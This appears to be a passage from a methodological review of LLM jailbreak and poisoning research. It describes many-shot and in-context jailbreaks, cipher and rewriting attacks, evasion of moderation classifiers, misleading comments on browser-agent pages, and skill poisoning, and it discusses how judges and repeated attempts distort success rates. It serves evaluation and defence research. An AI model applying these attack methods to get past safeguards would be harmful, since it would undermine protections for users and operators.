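$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. They fitted the equation separately for each model. If $\beta_2$ is zero, benign examples make no difference for a given number of harmful ones. A negative value means that benign examples dilute the effect of the harmful ones, and a positive value means that they amplify it. With natural logarithms, going from no benign examples to 31 multiplies the odds by $32^{\beta_2}$.

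| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by, with 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

If Gemma complied with half of the requests, adding 31 benign examples would lower the odds of compliance from 1 to about 0.5, and the compliance rate to about one third. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but small, and with about 42,000 replies in the analysis, even a slight effect can reach significance.

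Benign demonstrations can outweigh harmful ones in the same prompt. With 48 benign demonstrations followed by 16 harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. An evaluator who ran only that prompt would conclude that harmful examples make the model safer. With 16 benign and 48 harmful demonstrations, the model complied 17 points more often than with none.

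### Order and copied phrases

Dai and Patel also kept the mix fixed and changed only the order. With 32 examples of each kind, compliance varied between orders by 35 points in Gemma-4-31B, and by about 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the request.

When Gemma was shown 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, it complied with 51 per cent of requests if the harmful examples came last. In the other orders it complied with 22 to 32 per cent, against a baseline of 22 per cent. The same 64 examples could therefore appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on their order. The regression used the order that favours the attacker, so its coefficients may not hold for a random order.

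A low success rate might mean that the model ignored the demonstrations, or that it learned from them and refused anyway. To tell these apart, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same short phrase and counted how often the model copied it. Llama-3.1-8B copied a neutral opening phrase in 87 per cent of its refusals, so it had learned the format but not the behaviour. Across different mixes of examples, it copied that phrase 86 to 92 per cent of the time, while its compliance ranged from well below the baseline to well above it.

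Gemma-4-31B behaved differently. When the phrase was an offer to help, Gemma copied it in 52% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals, so a refusal without the phrase does not prove that Gemma ignored the examples.

A marker phrase is easy to add to a jailbreak test, but it belongs in a separate run because it can affect the result. One such phrase, an offer to help, raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma.

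### A comparison with multimodal models

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attacker altered the demonstrations' text, images or both. In every model, the success rate rose with the number of harmful demonstrations. With altered text, the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 11 per cent with no harmful demonstrations to 47 per cent with 12.

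The attacker altered the final request in the same way as the demonstrations, so the run without demonstrations is already an attack. When the attacker altered both text and images, Qwen3-VL-2B gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of requests with no demonstrations and 73 per cent with 12 demonstrations. More than half of the final rate therefore did not come from in-context learning, and reporting only the 73 per cent would overstate the effect of the demonstrations.

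Zhang and colleagues conclude that benign demonstrations counteract harmful ones. Their main test used eight demonstrations and varied the harmful share, so each extra harmful demonstration replaced a benign one. This test cannot show whether the success rate depends only on the number of harmful demonstrations or also on the number of benign ones. Their results allow a better comparison, between four harmful demonstrations alone and four harmful with four benign. The success rate was lower with the benign demonstrations in all 21 combinations of model and attack type, by 0.6 to 10.9 points.

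This looks like the dilution in Llama and Gemma, and it extends to two commercial models, but it may not be the same effect. Zhang and colleagues describe benign demonstrations as evidence for safe behaviour, such as refusals, while Dai and Patel's demonstrations show an assistant being helpful. It would be no surprise if examples of refusal led to more refusals. Dilution by ordinary helpful answers is harder to explain, and Dai and Patel found it in only two of their four models.

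### Power laws in the number of shots

The main evidence that jailbreaks by demonstration and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). *Many-shot Jailbreaking* used prompts with up to 256 harmful demonstrations, which long context windows had recently made possible. The models tested were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now old. On requests for deceptive content, Claude 2.0 complied about 1 per cent of the time with 8 demonstrations, 18 per cent with 32 and 73 per cent with 205.

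A success rate stays near zero until an attack starts to work, so it reveals little about short prompts. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of shots $n$:

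$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ determines how fast the model learns from more examples, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If $\alpha$ is also 0.5, going from 16 shots to 64 halves the value.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six harmless datasets covering logic, trivia and common sense. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from harmful demonstrations, as one would expect if the attack relied on a general skill that improves with size. They cautiously took these results as some evidence that models learn from harmful and harmless demonstrations through related mechanisms.

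Finding power laws for both harmless tasks and jailbreaks may suggest a shared mechanism, but many different processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues' theoretical appendix describes two in a simplified model. In one, the model averages information across the examples, and the average stabilizes as their number grows. In the other, the model's attention to the marker that opens the prompt gradually falls. Both give a curve that falls as $1/n$, so we cannot tell from the shape alone which process is responsible, or whether harmless tasks and jailbreaks involve the same one.

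The two sets of measurements also came from different models. Anil and colleagues ran the harmless tasks on the base model for Claude 2.0, which had not yet been trained to be a safe assistant, and the jailbreaks on finished chat models. A closer comparison would use one chat model for both.

The probability of a specific harmful reply is also hard to interpret, because it can rise either when the model becomes more willing to help or when it learns the style of the demonstrated answers. Dai and Patel's results on copied phrases show that these two effects can occur separately. Style may explain part of the curve, but not all of it, since the share of harmful replies rose as well.

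Other controls in the study support this more directly. When the demonstrations came only from the discrimination category, the attack failed to elicit deceptive content, even though the prompts contained just as many harmful answers. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. Both sets of prompts were long and contained harmful wording, so the variety of the examples must have mattered. In most of the other categories that Anil and colleagues tested, however, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack.

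*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 48 shots. Panickssery also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

The two studies found different effects from changing the format. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark who is speaking, the attack seemed to become slightly more effective. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced Llama's standard markers with invented ones, judges rated 99 per cent of its replies to one set of harmful questions as appropriate, up from about 55 per cent. They suspect that such a small model could not make sense of the new markers. An evaluator should test both formats before attributing a result to the content of the demonstrations.

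They also disagree about whether training can weaken the effect of adding shots. Anil and colleagues found that safety training increased the number of shots an attack needed but did not slow the model's learning from harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with invented markers followed by proper replies. After this training, adding shots strengthened the attack much less. At the maximum number of shots, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55 to 98 per cent on the same harmful questions, and from under 5 to at least 97 per cent in a test of whether the model would insult the user.

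The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery showed it rows of ones and zeros with each digit labelled odd or even. They gave no instructions, so the model could work out the task only from the demonstrations, and it did as well as it had before the training. At least in this model, the training removed most of the vulnerability without damaging the harmless skill, although the training data had included some number-sequence tasks to protect that skill.

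This does not prove that the mechanisms are separate. The trained model might still learn from harmful examples in the usual way but detect the attack and refuse. A more direct test would switch off the attention heads that carry information from the demonstrations, as Jiao and colleagues did for arithmetic, and measure both harmless learning and jailbreaks in the same model. If both fell, and switching off random heads had no such effect, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than two similar curves.

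## Tasks that combine a checkable answer with a real harm

Some recent tests try to combine the known labels of film-review classification with the high stakes of harmful requests, which have no answer key. They use classifiers that protect people from harmful text, jailbreaks on questions with known answers, or choices by software agents that code can mark as right or wrong. Most of these tests tamper with something other than demonstrations, so for now they can supplement classification and jailbreak tasks but not replace them.

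### Classifiers that protect people

He and colleagues applied their two criteria, wide use in earlier research and a strong incentive to evade, to choose three tasks:

- Sentiment analysis uses 4,360 sentences from SST-2, and the attacker tries to pass off negative text as positive.
- Toxicity classification uses 5,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and the attacker tries to get toxic comments past the filter.
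- Illicit promotion uses 5,600 texts from search engines and social networks. Half of them advertise illegal goods or services, and the attacker tries to make these look harmless.

The incentive is obvious for the last two. It is weaker for sentiment, although He and colleagues argue that operators often want to filter out negative text.

The attacker is the text's author and can change only the query, not the demonstrations. They can add false statements about the text's label, imitate the layout of the demonstrations so that the model labels a harmless text instead, or surround the text with harmless material. The table gives the drop in recall in percentage points, first for Llama-3.1-8B with 32 demonstrations and then for DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from 2025. The bottom row gives clean recall, the largest possible drop.

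| What the author adds | Sentiment | Toxicity | Illicit promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about the label | 95.3 / 19.6 | 69.2 / 8.0 | 78.9 / 60.2 |
| Imitation demonstrations | 95.3 / 87.9 | 88.4 / 82.2 | 95.7 / 74.8 |
| Harmless surrounding text | 95.3 / 97.9 | 83.2 / 40.8 | 47.9 / 14.5 |
| Clean recall | 95.3 / 97.9 | 88.4 / 84.0 | 95.7 / 74.8 |

Llama's highest figures, 95.3 on sentiment and 88.4 on toxicity, equal its clean recall, so the attack succeeded on every text the classifier would otherwise have caught. The gap between the two figures comes from the classifier's clean performance, not from the strength of the attack.

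Four older attacks, which change characters or words, did far worse. Their best results were about 12 points on sentiment, 10 on illicit promotion and 8 on toxicity, and most of their results were close to zero. The comparison is somewhat uneven. The older attacks normally query their target many times, but He and colleagues let them query only a substitute model. They also limited the older attacks to 16 changes, while the newer attacks could add whole texts.

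He et al. chose the best settings for their attacks by measuring success against Llama. A real author without access to the classifier could not do this. On illicit promotion, imitation demonstrations removed between 18 and 100 per cent of Llama's clean recall, depending on the layout and label words. The DeepSeek results are a fairer test because they reuse the settings chosen on Llama. But DeepSeek classified best with no demonstrations, so an attack on it may have little to do with in-context learning.

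The results also show an advantage of moderation tasks over sentiment tasks. A toxic comment is still toxic when harmless text surrounds it, so the correct label doesn't change. But a reasonable person might call a passage positive if it has one negative sentence among 16 positive ones. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. Surrounding text made the model fail completely on sentiment, but reduced its recall by only about half on toxicity and a fifth on illicit promotion. Part of the 97.9-point "success" on sentiment may therefore come from the model giving a defensible answer.

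### Defences and false alarms

The most effective single defence was to include attacked texts, correctly labelled, among the demonstrations. On toxicity, this reduced the success of false statements from 62 to 5 points and of surrounding text from 83 to 26, while accuracy on clean text fell by only 2.4 points. Imitation demonstrations still succeeded every time.

He and colleagues then combined it with a warning in the prompt and random strings in place of the usual layout markers. They report that a joint defence can deal with all three attacks while losing less than 5 per cent of accuracy, but their detailed results are less encouraging. The combination stopped nearly all imitation attacks on toxicity and all of them on illicit promotion, but lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. A version that stayed within the 5 per cent limit on toxicity gave no protection against imitation. On sentiment,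 a version that lost less accuracy halved the attack's success.

Accuracy on clean text matters here because a filter that blocked everything would be impossible to evade. Even with no defence applied, Llama wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the legitimate texts in the illicit promotion test. An evaluator should therefore report false alarms alongside recall, an extra step that film-review tasks do not require.

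Moderation tasks are as easy to score as other classification tasks, and they give the attacker a plausible motive. But the evaluator has to accept someone's judgement of what counts as toxic. To test corrupted demonstrations instead, an evaluator could keep the same comments and labels and let the attacker change only the 32 demonstrations.

### Jailbreaks on questions with known answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the need to judge harmful answers by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers and then jailbreaking them. Their main question sets were 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, from a collection called WMDP, and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They produced refusals in three ways:

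- A system prompt told the model not to answer questions on the topic. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6 per cent of questions, but the 8B and 405B versions refused only 70 and 78 per cent.
- Fine-tuning on examples of refusal made the 8B and 70B models refuse about 95 per cent.
- Rewording the mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking triggered a model's existing safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93 per cent of these.

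Strange wording can make a problem harder even when nothing in it is harmful. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made a second, harmless version of the reworded problems, about unicorns, potions and the like, and used it as the baseline. Llama 3.1 405B answered 95 per cent of the ordinary GSM8K questions correctly but only 52 per cent of the fantasy versions. Without the fantasy baseline, an evaluator could blame the jailbreak for errors caused by the rewording.

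They report two results for each attack. The success rate is the share of questions that the model does not refuse. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys. If $B$ is the accuracy of the original model, before it learned to refuse, and $U$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers, the tax is

$$T = \frac{B-U}{B}$$

The tax varied widely, reaching 92 per cent at its highest. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request had a tax of 91 per cent on GSM8K against Llama 3.1 70B with the refusal prompt. Accuracy fell from 94 per cent for the original model to about 8 per cent for the jailbroken answers. On the reworded problems, rewriting attacks of this kind got past Claude's refusals more than 99 per cent of the time and reduced its accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

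When Nikolić and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to answer after all, accuracy returned to its original level. The loss therefore came from the more elaborate attacks, not from learning to refuse. The rewriting attack may have partly garbled the questions, although the researchers had told the rewriting model to leave them intact.

### How the many-shot attack did

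Many-shot jailbreaking was the only one of the eight attacks that used demonstrations, with 50, 100 or 200 examples on the forbidden topic. It succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of the WMDP questions against Llama 3.1 70B with the refusal prompt, but the answers it obtained were almost as accurate as the original model's. It also largely preserved accuracy on GSM8K, and was one of only two attacks that consistently did so in the tests on the 405B model.

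An attack with a low tax can still yield few correct answers. The original 70B model answered 79 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly. If an attack gets a reply to 20 per cent of the questions with no loss of accuracy, the attacker gets correct answers to about 16 per cent of the set. An attack that always got a reply but halved the accuracy would yield about 40 per cent. An evaluator needs both the success rate and the tax to compare the two attacks.

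The tax may also understate how much ability the model loses under an attack that rarely succeeds. Nikolić and colleagues calculate $B$ on all the questions but $U$ only on those the jailbroken model answered. If that model tends to answer the easy questions, the attack will appear to preserve more of its ability than it does. Comparing the two models on the same questions would be better. The demonstrations could hide some damage too, since solved problems may help the model solve the next one. An evaluator could check for this by giving the original model the same demonstrations.

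### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high in the 405B model as in the smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on harmless biology questions from five benchmarks. Averaged over the jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent.

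The studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at decoding these ciphers. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Their results still refute the idea that jailbreaks necessarily make a capable model much less useful.

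These results give much less evidence about demonstrations. Only one of the 28 attacks used a many-shot pattern, and it also included other tricks. The questions were harmless, so the attacks didn't have to overcome a refusal. The test measured how well a model answers questions that a jailbreak has disguised, so a jailbreak would get the same result even if it never worked on a harmful request.

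The type of question may also affect the tax. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 22 per cent on their most reasoning-heavy benchmark and 12 per cent on the least, but they caution that five benchmarks are too few to be conclusive. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear rise in the tax as mathematics problems became harder. A small loss on multiple-choice biology may not mean a small loss on a long practical task. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40 per cent on an agent task under a selection of the jailbreaks.

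These tests mark answers exactly instead of relying on a judge's opinion of their usefulness, but they don't reproduce real refusals of harmful requests. A model told to avoid mathematics may be easier or harder to jailbreak than one trained not to help with weapons. The reworded problems come closest because they trigger the model's own refusals, but the answer to a maths problem about bombs is still harmless. Measuring the jailbreak tax directly on harmful tasks would require a version of the model without safety training, and Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to one.

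### Choices by browser agents

An agent that clicks the wrong button can do damage without writing anything harmful. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,440 small browser tasks. Each page contains some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. The agent must work out the answer from the numbers and click the matching button, and an exact rule determines which button is correct. The six task families cover comparisons, sums, differences, longer expressions, products and percentages. Each family has eight levels of difficulty, with 30 tasks per level.

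The attacker can change only the comment, so the correct button stays the same. In one version the comment gives a false answer, and in another it gives a false meaning for the numbers, such as that they are negative. An attack succeeds only if the agent clicks the specific wrong button the attacker chose.

Li and colleagues tested four models that return a choice and a confidence level without writing out any reasoning. Percentages in the table are out of all 1,440 tasks.

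| Model | Clean accuracy | False answer succeeds | False meaning succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 | 62.5 | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79.0 | 63.0 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 84.2 |

On average, clean accuracy was 91.0 per cent and at least one of the two comments succeeded on 81.2 per cent of tasks. Li and colleagues call the second figure the "two-shot" success rate, a confusing name in this field because it refers to two attack attempts and the prompts contain no demonstrations. The benchmark tests false context on a page, which is a different threat from tampered examples.

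Grading tasks by difficulty makes the errors easier to interpret. As the arithmetic became harder, false answers succeeded more often and false meanings less often. Li and colleagues suggest that a model accepts a supplied answer when it cannot easily do the calculation, but can be misled about the numbers when it can calculate with them. With only easy or only hard tasks, one type of comment would have looked much more dangerous than the other.

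The models' lack of written reasoning also seems to matter. On a sample of 48 tasks, GPT-6 Luna Decisions answered 29 per cent of the tampered versions correctly, while the ordinary chat version of the same base model answered 83 per cent correctly after reasoning briefly. The attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 17 per cent against the chat version. With reasoning turned off, they succeeded against the chat version 35 per cent of the time, so more than half of the drop came from something other than reasoning.

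The benchmark lets the evaluator score answers exactly and fully control what changes. The financial harm is still hypothetical, because Li and colleagues have in mind decisions such as comparing suppliers' quotes or checking invoices, but their pages contain only arithmetic. The same scoring rule would work for attacks on demonstrations if the attacker could tamper with solved examples shown before the page.

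### Poisoned experience

Some agents turn records of past successes into written "skills" that guide later work. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, studied an attacker who chooses which successful records the agent learns from and adds notes to them, but cannot edit the records' outcomes or the resulting skill. The aim is to make the agent apply a habit where it doesn't belong. The later tasks come from three existing datasets:

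- HANS asks whether one sentence follows from another and is designed to catch models that rely on shared words.
- PAWS asks whether two sentences with similar wording mean the same thing.
- DS1000 asks for short data-analysis programs, which code can run and check.

HANS and PAWS are ordinary classification, so this research on agents still depends heavily on one of the two older task families.

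Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, "adoption" and a strict attack success rate. Adoption is the share of tasks in which the skill appears to influence the agent. The strict rate counts a task only if the agent solves it without the attack, fails it under attack, and shows signs of the intended bad habit. With 15 poisoned records and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack scored 96 per cent on PAWS in a system that puts the skill into every prompt, but only 18 per cent in one that retrieves skills when they seem relevant. The attack and dataset were the same, so how a system stores and supplies experience can matter as much as the task.

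The adoption rate, which is how often the agent uses its skill, is a poor measure of harm. In the first system, the agent used its skill on 99 per cent of PAWS tasks even with no attack. One attack also reached 99 per cent adoption on these tasks but succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

The strict rate can mislead in the other direction, by understating an attack's damage. On HANS, in the system that retrieves skills, an adapted version of Srivastava and He's memory attack reduced accuracy from 94 to 13 per cent, while SkillPoison reduced it to 24 per cent. Yet the strict success rate was 28 per cent for the memory attack and 74 per cent for SkillPoison, because most of the errors under the memory attack did not show the intended habit. A researcher studying how the poison works needs the strict rate, but an operator would care more about the lost accuracy. On HANS and PAWS, both adoption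 and the strict rate rely partly on the model's own account of whether it used the skill, which may be wrong.

The agent in these tests reads a skill distilled from the records but does not get the records themselves as demonstrations. The results are evidence about poisoned learning from experience, but a system that puts the original records into the prompt could behave differently.

### What these tasks can replace

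A test meant to show that corrupted labels cause harm could use moderation tasks instead of the film reviews in SST-2. Moderation is also a classification task, so the scoring and controls would stay the same. SST-2 would remain useful for comparison with older results.

Questions with known answers cannot replace harmful requests, because whether a model breaks an artificial rule is weak evidence about its safety training. They are a good second test for an attack that has already worked on harmful requests. Once the harmful requests have shown how often the model stops refusing, the questions can be used to estimate how much of its ability survives the attack.

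Agent tasks support a different claim, that false or poisoned context can make software take a wrong action. A model could resist harmful demonstrations in a chat and still click the wrong button because of a comment on a web page. An evaluator needs to run both tests to make claims about both chat responses and agent actions.

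## How the judge, the attempts and the test set change the verdict

Two studies of the same attack on the same model can report success rates more than 50 percentage points apart. The choice of judge and the number of attempts can each produce a gap that large, and a small test set adds further uncertainty.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, all small open-weight models, using the common subset of 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the replies in three ways: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table combines the three models, so each percentage is out of 150 cases.

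| Attack | What the attacker changes | Replies generated per request | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The language of the request | 4 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | The wording, which a second model revises | Up to 9 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | The wording, which the target model revises | Up to 25 | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | The setting, which becomes a science-fiction story | 1 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
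| GCG | Tokens added after the request | 1 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | Text added before the request | 1 | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | The argument for answering | 5 | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-Context Attack | Harmful demonstrations before the request | 1 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | Nothing | 1 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one Vicuna reply to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 of the replies only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

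The rubric is sometimes more lenient than the classifier, and even than the refusal-phrase search. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while the rubric gave it 37 per cent. On Vicuna, the refusal-phrase search gave the In-Context Attack 40 per cent and the rubric gave it 44 per cent. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert one judge's rates into another's.

Nguyen and colleagues explain how a judge can reverse a ranking. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The reported rate is

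$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attack A really works on 30 per cent of requests and attack B on 10 per cent, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of real successes from both. Suppose it also wrongly accepts 5 per cent of A's failures but 60 per cent of B's, perhaps because B produces a lot of harmless translations. A will then score about 31 per cent and B 63 per cent. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore still be unfair to a particular attack.

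The rubric results have weaknesses too. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts in this setting against independent human labels. The same model also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first when Qwen3-30B was the judge. The shared model may not explain that ranking, since PAIR used Qwen3-30B to guide its search and ranked only sixth.

### The chance of at least one success

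Four of the eight attacks produced several replies to each request, and under the refusal-phrase search and the rubric, one passing reply was enough for the request to count as a success. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

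$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For an attack that works one time in a hundred, $p = 0.01$:

| Attempts ($K$) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 1% | 10% | 39% | 60% | 63% | 98% |

Two papers could thus test the same attack and correctly report very different success rates, 60 per cent with 90 attempts allowed and 1 per cent with only one.

The first of the formula's two assumptions is that attempts are independent. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a hundred identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. If the attacker uses each reply to improve the next prompt, as in PAIR, the probability of success changes from one attempt to the next.

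When an evaluator applies the formula to a whole test set, the second assumption requires every request to be equally hard. Suppose half the requests have a 2 per cent chance per attempt and the other half never work. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts the success rate is 43 per cent instead of 63, and it can never exceed 50. Using an average rate in the formula overstates the effect of extra attempts whenever requests differ in difficulty.

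DeepInception seems to be an example. On Vicuna it scored 32 per cent under the rubric with one reply per request. The formula predicts 85 per cent with five replies, but Nguyen and colleagues measured 66 per cent, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

### A ranking that reversed

The five-reply run was part of a test in which Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts two attacks on Vicuna were allowed. At first, DeepInception had one reply and the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. They then gave DeepInception five replies and the rewriting attack a single search of up to five rounds.

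| | DeepInception | Rewriting | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% | 64% | Rewriting by 32 points |
| Revised budgets | 66% | 16% | DeepInception by 50 points |

The revised test is closer to equal, but rewriting still made extra calls to the model to revise the request and check for refusals. Rewriting also lost four of its starting points along with most of its replies, and the lost starting points may explain most of the fall in its success rate. If one search succeeds 16 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five independent searches succeeds, close to the 64 per cent in the original test.

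Neither row shows which attack is better. An evaluator could compare the attacks more usefully by plotting each one's success rate against its number of replies and reporting its other computation separately.

### Asking the same question 100 times

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times with no attack. They ran the model in Ollama at its default temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary. With one reply per request, the model's baseline rate was 0 per cent under all three judges. With 100 replies, the rate was 100 per cent by refusal phrases, 80 per cent by the classifier and 50 per cent by the rubric.

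The first figure means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that included words from the request. One of the researchers read the replies and put the rate at about 42 per cent, but this was an informal check with no written criteria.

A baseline of 0 is consistent with a success rate of 50 per cent after 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success, that rate would imply about 0.7 per cent per attempt. A single pass through 50 requests would then produce no successes about 70 per cent of the time, so a baseline of 0 out of 50 is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a user who asks again.

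More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one "success" among 100 harmless replies 63 per cent of the time. The rubric's 50 per cent could consist entirely of such errors. The manual check makes this unlikely, but evaluators should still validate a judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best reply, not only on single replies.

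In the main table, the best of the eight attacks on Llama 2-7B under the rubric was DeepInception, at 30 per cent. Repeating the original request did better than that. The comparison is unfair to the attacks because none of them had 100 replies. But without a baseline that has the same number of attempts, an evaluator can easily credit an attack with successes that came from trying repeatedly.

### Best, average and combined rates

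Attacks also have settings, such as the number of demonstrations or the choice of template. A researcher who tries many settings and publishes the best result has in effect used extra attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) want researchers to report three figures: the best success rate, the mean rate over all settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting worked (union coverage).

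Maple and colleagues tested two attacks, bijection learning and PAIR, on 100 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Bijection learning uses in-context examples to teach the model a code that replaces some letters with other symbols, then sends the request in that code. They tried six versions of the code, each with six different numbers of examples, for a total of 36 settings. For PAIR, they tried three templates with one, two or three rounds of revision.

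| Attack and model | Settings | Best | Mean | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

They also calculate how far the best rate exceeds the mean, as a share of the best:

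$$\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

For bijection learning on Mistral-7B this value is $(81-15.9)/81 = 0.80$, and for PAIR it is 0.42. Bijection learning had the higher best rate, but PAIR was far less sensitive to its settings, which comparing only the best rates would not show.

The mean is also flawed because it depends on which settings the researcher includes. Fifteen of the 36 settings scored zero on Mistral-7B, while the six in which the code left every letter unchanged averaged 66 per cent. Adding more settings in which the attack fails would lower the mean without making the attack any less dangerous.

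Those six settings include the most successful version of a coding attack, which had a success rate of 81 per cent even though the request was not in code. Maple and colleagues give no baseline rate for Mistral-7B, so we cannot tell how much of the 81 per cent the attack added.

Union coverage needs careful reading too. Maple and colleagues argue that different templates succeed on different requests, since the union is well above the best single rate. But repeated attempts would produce such a gap even if the templates had no special strengths. After one round on Mistral-7B, PAIR's three templates scored 19, 17 and 24 per cent. Three unrelated attempts at those rates would together cover

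$$1-(0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76) = 49\%$$

of the requests, and the measured union was 48 per cent. After three rounds, the same calculation gives 93 per cent, against a measured 88. To show that variety helps, an evaluator would have to compare the union of several settings with the same number of runs of the best one.

Maple and colleagues' proposal is still a clear improvement on publishing the best rate alone, and it takes little extra work when the researcher has already run the settings. Publishing the outcome for every request under every setting would be even more useful, because readers could then calculate whichever summary suits their threat model.

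### Fifty cases or five hundred

A test set is a sample of the requests or texts an attacker might use, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent cases, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This breaks down near 0 and 100 per cent. With no successes at all, it gives a margin of zero, as though the evaluator were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, avoids this problem:

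| Observed rate | 50 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 7% | 0 to 1% |
| 10% | 4 to 21% | 8 to 13% |
| 50% | 37 to 63% | 46 to 54% |

The difference between two rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. If both rates are near 50 per cent and come from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points with 50 cases in each sample and about 6 points with 500.

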